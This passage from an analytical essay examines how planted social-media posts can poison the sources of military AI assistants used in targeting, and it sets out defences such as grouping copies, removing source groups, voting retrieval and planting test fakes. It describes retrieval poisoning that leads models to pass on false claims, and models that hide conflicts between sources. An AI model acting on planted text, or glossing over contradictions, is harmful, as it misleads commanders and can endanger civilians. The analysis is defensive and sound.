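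This measure misses reworded copies. "Trucks keep delivering to the disused refrigerated warehouse" shares no run with the original and scores zero. Comparing embeddings would catch such copies, but two residents who saw the lorries independently would also write posts with similar meanings, and software that merged those posts would throw away real confirmation. In the earlier invented example, three independent reports raised the probability that a building was military to 75 per cent, but merging them into one would leave it at 25 per cent.

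Shared mistakes are better evidence of a common source than shared meaning. Scholars work out which medieval manuscripts were copied from which by looking for common errors, because two scribes seldom make the same unusual mistake by chance. Similarly, posts that share a misspelt street name or the same badly cropped photograph probably have a common origin. Accounts that opened in the same week and always post within minutes of each other are also suspicious, although a real explosion makes many people post at once.

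How the staff handles a group of reports that share a source matters as much as finding the group. In the tests by Metales and colleagues, a note that three reports were one wire story worked for Gemini 2.5 Pro but not for Llama 3.2. Deleting the copies would have worked better for the two small models, which rejected most false claims when they saw only one report. It would hardly have helped Gemini 2.5 Flash, which accepted nearly all false claims after seeing a single report.

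To trace a summary's sources, software splits the summary into separate claims, finds the passage behind each one, and checks whether the passage supports it. It then follows the passage to the post in its original language, and from there to the earliest version in that post's group. The last step, from the earliest version to whatever its author saw, needs a person or a sensor.

Tracing would expose invented facts, such as the cashier's skills in Wirth's experiment with CVs, but not a slanted arrangement of true ones. It would also miss omissions, because a missing line has no source to check. Staff can cover part of that gap by having software list the retrieved passages that the summary doesn't use. If the summary cites six passages out of twenty, the officer can skim the other fourteen, which may include a post about lorries.

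### Removing a source and asking again

The remove-one-source test shows how much an answer depends on a particular item. The software deletes one retrieved passage, keeps the question, the instructions and the other passages the same, and has the model answer again. It then restores that passage and repeats the process for each of the others. It mustn't rerun the search after a deletion, because the search might return another copy of the deleted passage.

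Deleting one passage at a time can fail to reveal that an answer depends on a planted report when other copies remain. Metales and colleagues didn't run this test, but their 2026 figures indicate the likely result. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted almost as many false claims after one copy of a report as after three. Deleting one or two of the three would barely change its answers, so an officer might conclude that the claim was well supported. Deleting all three would expose the dependence, since the models accepted almost none of these claims without a report. Partial deletion can even make a false claim look stronger. phi4 accepted fewer false claims with ten copies than with three, so removing seven of the ten would make it more likely to accept the claim.

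The software should therefore remove one whole group at a time. If twenty passages include five versions of one post, there are sixteen groups, and the test needs seventeen answers, the original plus one for each removed group. Because a model's wording varies from run to run, the staff might generate each answer five times, for a total of 85. That is too many for every question but practical for a claim that supports a nomination. Testing every pair of groups, in case the enemy has planted two stories that look unrelated, would add 120 combinations.

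A changed answer shows only that the claim depends on one origin. Deleting the resident's true post about lorries would give the same result as deleting the planted one about flour. It also helps to ask the question once with every passage removed. If the model still describes the cold store as a flour warehouse, the claim comes from its weights, which deleting posts one by one would not have revealed.

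### Retrieval that tolerates some bad documents

Some systems are designed on the assumption that bad documents will reach the model, so they limit how much each one can affect the answer. In one design, the model answers the question from each passage separately, or says that the passage has no relevant information. Ordinary software then counts the answers. A planted passage gets one vote, whether it contains a claim or an instruction. A rule requiring at least two votes for an answer would stop the 2025 attack that needs only one planted text per question, as long as the attacker plants only one.

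The protection depends entirely on genuine votes outnumbering false ones. In the earlier example of a town with six genuine posts and ten planted ones, the false answer would win by ten votes to six. Counting one vote per origin would make the genuine answer win by six to one, but only if the software recognised that the ten posts had a common author. Indexing can also create extra votes. If the software splits one long article into four passages, a counting program would give that article four votes unless it grouped the passages first.

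A minimum number of votes is also a problem for intelligence work, where the most valuable report may come from the only person who saw something. A rule that discards claims with a single supporter would stop one planted post about the bakery, but it would also discard the report from the only resident who noticed the lorries. The staff could instead keep single-source claims out of the summary and put them on a separate list for an analyst to read.

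### Planting one's own fakes

A staff that catches five planted posts in a week doesn't know whether the enemy planted six or sixty. It can estimate the number by adding its own fakes to the posts it collects and counting how many its software and analysts catch. Airport security does something similar by projecting images of weapons onto the X-ray pictures of harmless bags.

Suppose the staff adds 50 fakes and catches 35, a miss rate of 30 per cent. With so few trials, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19 to 44 per cent. If the staff also caught 14 enemy plants in the same period, it could estimate that the enemy had planted about 14 / 0.7 = 20 and that six got through. The estimate holds only if the staff's fakes are as hard to spot as the enemy's. If the enemy imitates the local dialect better, the real number of enemy plants is higher.

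The staff can also use the fakes to find where planted claims get through, by counting how many its collection program picked up, how many the search returned, how many the assistant repeated and how many an analyst questioned. Those counts would replace the invented percentages in the chain from post to nomination. No armed force appears to have published such figures. Hershkovitz recommends a related exercise in which analysts and decision-makers work with plausible but unreliable AI outputs.

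A forgotten fake could end up in a real report or in the next model's training data. The staff should insert the fakes into its own copy of the stream, never on the public web, and have software keep a list of them and delete them before anyone acts on them. The fakes should describe invented places, so that nobody is endangered if the list fails.

### Nine real alarms in 209

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when planted items are rare. Suppose a staff collects 10,000 items a day, 10 of them planted, and its detector catches 90 per cent of the planted items and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest. Each day it would flag about 9 planted items and 200 others. Those accuracy rates are optimistic for text written to pass as honest.

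| | Planted | Not planted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |
| Flagged | 9 | about 200 | about 209 |
| Not flagged | 1 | about 9,790 | about 9,791 |

Only 9 of the 209 flagged items, about 4 per cent, are planted. Checking them all at ten minutes each would take about 35 hours, and an analyst who has just dismissed thirty false alarms is likely to dismiss the next one too quickly. Deleting all 209 items would remove the 9 plants but also about 200 legitimate reports.

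A second test helps if its errors are unrelated to the first one's. If it catches 80 per cent of plants and wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest items, it would reduce the 209 alarms to about 17, seven of them real. But two detectors that judge writing style would probably make the same mistakes, so a better second test would look at something else, such as the account's history.

It is more practical to start from the decisions and trace the items that support them. Suppose that 60 of the day's 10,000 items support a target nomination. An analyst could trace all 60 in ten hours, without relying on a detector that misses one plant in ten. Running the detector on only those 60 items would not by itself make its alarms more reliable. If plants were as rare there as elsewhere, it would raise about one alarm a day, and 96 per cent of its alarms would still be false. But an enemy who wants to influence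 targeting has reason to plant items about possible targets. If three of the day's ten plants were among the 60, the detector would raise about four alarms, and roughly 70 per cent of alarms would be real.

This approach works best against false incrimination, such as the claim about ammunition in the bakery, because that claim has to appear in a nomination to do harm. A post that protects the cold store works by preventing a nomination. The staff can catch some of these posts by also checking the claims that led an analyst to drop a site from consideration, but they can't do this for a site that nobody considered. Random checks won't find many of these posts either. An analyst who read 50 random items a day would have a 0.5 per cent chance of seeing any particular post among the 10,000.

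### Machines that sift machine-made text

Planted material may grow faster than any staff can hire analysts. Krohley (2025), in *Anchoring Intelligence*, argues that AI agents can now run thousands of false accounts at once, each with its own posting history, and write suitable posts in several languages. He reports that Chinese state-sponsored groups already use agents to do this. In his view, people alone can't keep up, and the US military urgently needs its own agents to identify synthetic content and counter the networks that spread it.

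The argument about volume is persuasive, but Krohley gives no detection rates, and the base-rate problem applies to agents as much as to simpler detectors. Whether text is synthetic is also a poor guide to whether it is false. A detector of machine-written text would flag a resident's honest post if she had used a chatbot to translate it from dialect into English, but it would miss a lie that an enemy officer wrote by hand.

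Agents look more useful for gathering evidence about a post than for judging it. For each of the 209 alarms, an agent could collect the account's history, look for earlier versions of the text and photographs, and list the posts that contradict it. An analyst would then read a page of findings, which might cut the time per alarm from ten minutes to two and the total from 35 hours to seven. The agent would read hostile pages, so it would also need the defences against planted instructions. Its visits could also show the enemy which posts had attracted attention, unless it worked from copies the staff had already collected.

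### Sources the adversary can't write to

Krohley doesn't expect machines to be enough, so he also wants people with first-hand access to write structured reports that go directly into the military's AI systems. At present, the military mostly uses soldiers to gather data points for others to interpret. Krohley would send academics to work alongside the soldiers. In The Forge in December 2025, Shaza Arif extended the idea by recommending independent kinds of sensors and data, so that an attack on one channel doesn't disable the whole system. Jones made the same point much earlier about fakes having to hold up across several channels.

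An enemy can plant evidence even in a channel he can't write to directly. He can't insert a sentence into a drone's video, but he can park empty lorries under the drone. He can also capture or turn a human source, as the British did with German spies. Independent channels help mainly because faking them takes substantial resources. A hundred posts require almost none, while a convincing convoy needs vehicles, fuel and drivers that the enemy could use elsewhere.

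The staff also has to ask a question it can answer through the channel. A drone can't show whether a crate holds flour or shells, but it can follow a lorry from the cold store. If the lorry stops at a bakery, the flour story becomes more likely, and if it drives to an artillery position, the story is almost certainly false. One such flight could be better evidence than all the posts, because the enemy would have to send real lorries to the wrong places to fake the result.

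One objection is that confirmation takes too long, and Arif accepts that putting people back into the process may deprive a commander of the speed that made AI attractive. The objection is strong for a missile launcher that will leave in ten minutes but much weaker for a building. The cold store will still be there tomorrow, and the school in Minab had been visibly separate from the naval compound for about a decade before the strike. If the building holds ammunition, the guns at the front will keep firing while the commander waits, but the commander can weigh that against the risk of hitting a bakery.

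The other objection is that confirmation may be impossible where it matters most. Air defences may keep drones away from an occupied town, and jamming may cut their links. Asking a resident to walk past the cold store and count lorries could get her killed, so the staff may decide not to. Satellites can photograph the town, but cloud blocks ordinary cameras, and an enemy who knows when a satellite passes can unload at other times. Radar satellites work through cloud and darkness, though their images are harder to interpret and would show the lorries but not their contents.

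## What a fluent answer tells a commander when sources may be planted

When no drone can reach a town and no resident can safely check a building there, an officer may have little information about it except the assistant's answer. Suppose the answer is: "The cold store is most likely a civilian food depot. Several local sources report regular flour deliveries, consistent with the bread shortage in the district." She has to decide how much weight to give its clear wording and plausible explanation.

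Readers easily confuse four properties of such an answer, and planted posts affect each of them differently:

| Property | What it means here | What planted posts do to it |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | The answer reads smoothly and hangs together | Little or nothing |
| Stated confidence | Words such as "most likely" | May raise it, because several posts agree |
| Accuracy on average | The share of all the assistant's answers that prove right | Almost nothing, because they affect few questions |
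| Accuracy on the question the enemy chose | How often the assistant is right about a site he wants to hide | May lower it drastically |

Only accuracy on the question the enemy chose bears directly on the commander's decision about the cold store, and she can't observe it. Fluency is the easiest property to observe, and models are good at it. The University of New Hampshire's *NSIA Scholarship in Action* (2026) describes a journal article that rated Gemini and Copilot on the US intelligence agencies' scale for analytic work. The models did best on tasks such as arguing clearly and logically, but struggled to describe the quality of sources, express uncertainty and separate facts from assumptions.

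A language model can also write fluently about problems it can't reliably solve. According to Military Strategy Magazine, trials with staff officers at the US Army War College showed that language models lacked reliable computation, geospatial reasoning and long-term memory. A model that can't work out whether a lorry could get from the railhead to the cold store in one night can still describe the journey in good English.

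### Why smooth prose is not evidence

The case against trusting fluency is short:

Premise 1: A language model writes about equally smooth prose whether the claim it passes on is true or false.

A sign that is equally likely whether a claim is true or false has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it should not change the reader's opinion of that claim.

Conclusion: The smoothness of an answer should not raise anyone's belief in the claim.

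The second premise is arithmetic, but the first is a claim about models and is probably only roughly true. A model may write a halting summary if it has only a few garbled posts to work from, and true events that are well reported may give it better material. But an enemy who has tested his posts on a similar model may give it cleaner text than a frightened resident does.

A fluent answer is still weak evidence if fluency depends slightly on whether the claim is true. In an invented example, answers read smoothly 95 per cent of the time when the claim is true and 85 per cent when it is false. The likelihood ratio is 95 / 85, or about 1.12, so an officer who gave the flour story an even chance of being true should raise her estimate to 53 per cent after reading a fluent answer. If the two figures were swapped, she should lower it to 47 per cent.

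The habit of trusting well-written reports has some basis. Until recently, a detailed, coherent account of a town usually had to come from someone who knew the town, or from a forger with time and skill. Language models have made such accounts very easy to produce, but readers may not have adjusted. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, warns that analysts may give AI-generated assessments too much weight because they sound authoritative.

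### Warnings, track records and human reports

A model's answer sometimes includes a warning that its sources disagree. The warning is evidence because it is more likely to appear when the passages conflict. Suppose the context window contains a conflicting post 20 per cent of the time when the flour story is true and 50 per cent when it is false, and that the model mentions the conflict in 60 per cent of those cases. A warning then appears in 12 per cent of the true cases and 30 per cent of the false ones. An officer who began by giving the story an even chance of being true should lower that estimate to about 29 per cent after a warning, but raise it only to about 56 per cent without one.

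A model's silence about conflicting reports is even less reassuring where the enemy has frightened residents out of posting, because the context window then holds nothing that contradicts him. Many models also fail to mention conflicts that are in the window. In tests by Schuster and colleagues, most models picked a side even when they could have declined to answer.

An assistant's good overall record can hide failures on the questions an enemy targets. Suppose a commander's staff has checked 1,000 past answers and found 950 of them right. The enemy then corrupts the sources for five of the next 1,000 questions, and the assistant gets only one of those five right. Its overall accuracy falls from 95 to about 94.6 per cent, a drop probably too small to notice, but its accuracy on the targeted questions is 20 per cent.

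A track record predicts performance on new questions that resemble the old ones. A weather forecaster's record is useful because nobody changes the weather to exploit her weaknesses. An enemy who plants sources to mislead an assistant concentrates on the locations he most wants to hide or have bombed, and those are likely to be the ones the commander asks about.

Laboratory results show that a good record can be a poor guide when conditions change. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) tested how well two language models could judge whether another system's predictions were reliable. The judges were right 95 per cent of the time on familiar kinds of data and 30 per cent of the time on unfamiliar kinds. When a written explanation came with the prediction, those figures were 98 and 15 per cent. The judges' average confidence rating stayed between 3.8 and 4.0 throughout. They were models, not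 officers, and nobody chose the unfamiliar data to mislead them, as an adversary would.

A good record can also make people check an assistant's answers less. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its quality warrants. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review which found that people made more errors from this bias when automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

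The assistant's track record still shows how often it errs when no one is trying to deceive it, and it should carry over well to questions whose sources the enemy can't add to or alter. A record that included tests with planted content would apply to a wider range of questions. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) draws a related distinction between reaching a correct conclusion and holding on to it under pressure. It argues that current benchmarks measure almost only the first, so a staff that picks its model from benchmark rankings may get one that is capable but easily swayed.

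Human reports can be fluent and wrong too, and in Minab people carried a false label through several reviews. An analyst's good prose is also weak evidence that she is right, but her commander can ask her how she knows, watch her hesitate, and learn over the years when she is guessing. An assistant asked the same question produces more text, written in the same way as its first answer. Researchers have measured whether that extra text helps the reader.

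### Whether readers can tell right answers from wrong ones

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people in the United States a series of questions with a model's answers. The answers were right between half and two thirds of the time. Participants had to estimate the probability that each answer was right, mostly from the model's explanation.

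The researchers then measured how often readers gave a randomly chosen right answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Readers who saw the models' ordinary explanations did so 59 to 60 per cent of the time. The models' internal probabilities, which users don't normally see, were higher for the right answer 75 to 78 per cent of the time.

Longer explanations raised readers' confidence without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Readers scored 54 per cent with long explanations and 57 per cent with a bare statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is A", a difference too small to matter. They understood plain expressions of doubt, and they judged answers better when the researchers selected cases where the wording matched the model's internal probability.

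Matching a model's wording to its internal probabilities could help an intelligence staff when the model lacks information, but would probably help much less against planted evidence. Three posts that agree about flour are likely to raise the model's internal probability for their claim, and the matched wording would then be confident. The models in the experiment were also old, and the readers were members of the public without expert knowledge.

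Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested readers who, much like the officer, had no means of checking an answer. They gave high-school graduates eight university-entrance problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry that were too hard for them, along with answers from the model DeepSeek R1. Half the answers were wrong, and participants earned a small bonus for each correct judgement. Each of five groups of 25 people saw a different kind of explanation. The percentages for wrong answers below are calculated from the accuracy figures in the paper, and the ratio is the likelihood ratio of a reader's "yes".

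| What readers saw with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 61% | 53% | 1.1 |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 1.3 |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 65% | 52% | 1.2 |
| The model's full reasoning text | 76% | 55% | 1.4 |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 1.4 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning text and one-sided arguments persuade readers without informing them, and that only two-sided arguments really help. Their figures support a weaker claim. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers by five percentage points, but with about a hundred wrong answers per group, that gap could be chance. Readers shown the full reasoning text told right answers from wrong ones nearly as well as readers shown both sides. More importantly, a reader's acceptance was weak evidence that an answer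 was right, whichever explanation the reader saw. Even with the best explanation, learning that a reader accepted an answer should raise an outsider's confidence in it from 50 per cent to less than 60 per cent.

When summarizing posts, the model would have to draw the arguments on both sides from the same twenty passages. If all the passages about the cold store came from the enemy, the case against flour being stored there would be weak, which might reassure the officer.

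Showing people the sources has drawbacks too. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) reports that people who checked facts with a model's help were overconfident when wrong, with average confidence above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. Those who read retrieved passages were more confident than those who read the model's explanation, whether their judgements were right or wrong. A link from the summary to the flour post lets the officer examine the account behind it, but if she only reads the post, she may become more confident in a false claim.

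### Experiments with cadets and soldiers

Military studies have mostly used simpler tasks than reading a summary. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. Participants then received advice, right or wrong at random, from what they believed was an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

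People with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. This suggests that people are most inclined to follow AI when they know a little about it. This should worry anyone who plans to prepare a staff with a one-hour course, although Horowitz and Kahn compared people with different backgrounds and did not train anybody. Switching was not always a mistake, since half the advice was right.

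Kahn and colleagues repeated the task in May 2025 with 236 West Point cadets and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the cadets followed wrong AI advice about 8 per cent of the time, compared with about 18 per cent for the civilians. The cadets switched their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" as when testing was still going on. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference.

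Relying on an assistant because it has passed its tests is probably good judgement for aircraft recognition. But the usual tests cover honest material, so a cadet who does this would be no safer from planted posts.

Kahn and colleagues also measured algorithm aversion, the rejection of sound automated advice. They report it in 44 per cent of the cadets' trials and 45 per cent of the civilians', but these figures look inflated. The cadets' analysis covers 516 trials, about as many as the whole group would have had with AI advice at the easier level (236 cadets × 5 trials × 4/9 ≈ 524). The count therefore seems to include cadets whose first answer already agreed with correct advice and who had no reason to switch. The researchers also caution that their measure can't separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's own first answer.

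"Black Box Warfare", the largest study of serving personnel, tested a close replica of a real AI targeting aid on 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. According to its abstract, quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the participants also tended to distrust the aid, especially when an attack could do great harm to civilians. Features that explained the aid's advice reduced the distrust. If explanations affect soldiers as they did Palod's readers, they would also make soldiers somewhat more likely to accept bad advice.

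These results weaken the common assumption that soldiers will believe whatever a screen shows them, but they don't establish how officers treat a summary of open sources. A cadet could check the answer by looking at the wings and tail again, while an officer has no way to look inside the cold store. The West Point experiment also could not measure errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm. Planted posts that protect a depot work by causing this kind of error.

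The armed forces could collect better evidence from their own staffs. Defense One (2026) found little sign that the Pentagon was monitoring how AI tools affect their users' judgement. A former senior military official suggested that rushed deployment might be the reason. He also said that pressure to find more targets grows as a war goes on, so any tendency to accept the assistant's answers may be stronger in the third week of a war than in a twelve-minute survey.

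### Impressions that outlast the evidence

People often keep an impression after they learn that the evidence for it was worthless, as Richards Heuer described in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). Suppose a report calls a cold store a food depot because of online posts about flour, and the staff deletes the line after learning that the enemy ran the accounts. An officer who read the report may still think of the cold store as a food depot.

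In one experiment he cites, volunteers tried to tell genuine suicide notes from invented ones, and the experimenters gave them scores unrelated to their performance. The volunteers kept judging their own ability by the scores even after learning the scores were false. Observers of the experiment also had trouble discarding the impression the scores had given.

Heuer tentatively explained that people build a causal story around a piece of evidence, and the story stays plausible after the evidence is discredited, so the bread shortage still seems to explain the lorries. He also saw that an analyst could easily excuse holding on to the story, for instance by arguing that a source under enemy control might have passed on true information. This is sometimes correct, because enemies do plant true reports, but the same argument could be used to defend almost any impression.

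How the officer should correct her estimate depends on why the enemy planted the flour posts. If he would have planted them whatever the building held, she should return to the estimate she had before she read them. If he would have planted them only to hide ammunition, the discovery that they were planted is evidence of ammunition, and she should think flour less likely than she did before she read them.

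Once software deletes a planted passage from a model's context window, the passage can't affect the next answer unless the system has saved notes from the earlier one. A commander can't clear her memory this way, but she can write down her estimate before she opens the model's summary and return to it later. For an important decision, the staff could also ask a colleague who has never seen the planted posts.

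### What too much distrust costs

An officer who stopped reading the assistant's summaries would make a different mistake by rejecting correct output. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) calls this underreliance and argues that it can do as much harm as overreliance, the acceptance of wrong AI output, though researchers have studied it less.

Suppose that 10,000 posts arrive each day, ten analysts can read 400 each, and a sound assistant would find a relevant post 80 per cent of the time. If a resident mentions lorries leaving the cold store for the front at night, the analysts alone have a 40 per cent chance of reading the post. An enemy who persuades the staff to switch the assistant off therefore halves the chance that they notice it. He achieves this denial for every site in the town, even if none of his false claims ever misled a model.

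It might not take much to persuade them, as Simpson argued in The Forge. Horowitz and Kahn cite research finding that people distrust a system more after seeing it fail, even if it is normally very reliable.

People have died because operators distrusted correct output. In 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on its own mistaken judgement.

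Wilcox and Pfaff (2025), in *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter*, compare the technology's arrival with that of tanks and aeroplanes, and warn the US Army against both underusing it and believing its salesmen. How far an officer should trust an answer depends on what the officer will do with it. Suppose that missing a depot is fifty times as bad as using up a drone flight. A flight is then worthwhile whenever the chance of finding a depot is above 2 per cent. In the earlier invented example, a single post that might be planted left a 13 per cent chance that a building was military. That is high enough to justify sending a drone where one can fly, but far too low to justify a strike.

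This is why it is hard to call summarising safe in general. In *AI and the Limits of Natural Language for Command*, a paper for the Australian Army, Freestone lists it as a low-stakes task for which language models are relatively safe, and advises against using them for tasks that need a high level of trust. That advice is sound for a summary that helps an analyst decide what to read. But if a summary is the only thing a commander reads before she approves a strike, summarising is as high-stakes as the strike itself.

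### Trust in single claims

One paragraph of a summary can mix lines that deserve very different treatment, so a general level of trust in the assistant is a poor guide. To judge a single line, the officer needs the chain of sources behind it, a list of who could have written to those sources, and the result of removing each source and asking again. For three lines about the town, the answers might look like this:

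| Line in the summary | Source chain | Who could have written to it | If software removes a source | What the line could support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lorries have been unloading at the cold store since Tuesday | One resident's post and four copies | Anyone with an account | The line disappears with the group of five | A drone flight |
| The bakery holds ammunition | One anonymous account, opened last month | Anyone with an account, including somebody with a grudge against the baker | The line disappears | A search for independent reports |
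| Soldiers have closed the road past the cold store | The force's own drone video and two residents' posts | Anyone, for the posts; nobody outside the force, for the video | The line survives the loss of either | A nomination, along with other evidence |

The bakery line and the lorry line might read equally well, and the model might rate both as likely. Even the road line isn't certain, because the enemy could stage a roadblock for the drone.

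Hershkovitz sets a similar goal for governments. They should be able to trace each item's origin and its route into their systems, judge how far to rely on it, and have a plan for when it proves unreliable. Present systems may make this difficult. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) argues that platforms which combine several models behind one interface conceal the processing underneath, so operators struggle to question where the data came from. Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards* sets out a research question from a US Air Force intelligence staff on how to verify that a model's summaries can be traced to their sources, so the staff probably has no settled method for doing this.

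Tracing also takes time. Woodcock and Dorsey relay reports that US forces attacked about 5,000 targets in 96 hours, and that the Pentagon hopes to generate up to 1,000 an hour. If each target depended on one claim that took ten minutes to trace, the reported pace would need about nine analysts at any moment. A thousand targets an hour would need about 167, and more if each target depended on several claims. At that pace, it would be hard to keep approval of targets from becoming "a mere formality", as Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London research institute, fears it could (quoted in Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*).

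A one-page brief is too short for source chains, but each line can end with a short note, such as "one anonymous account, nothing else supports this". Readers in an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues understood plain expressions of doubt, so commanders probably would too. Ordinary software should write the note from the stored records, because a language model might take its wording from the planted post.
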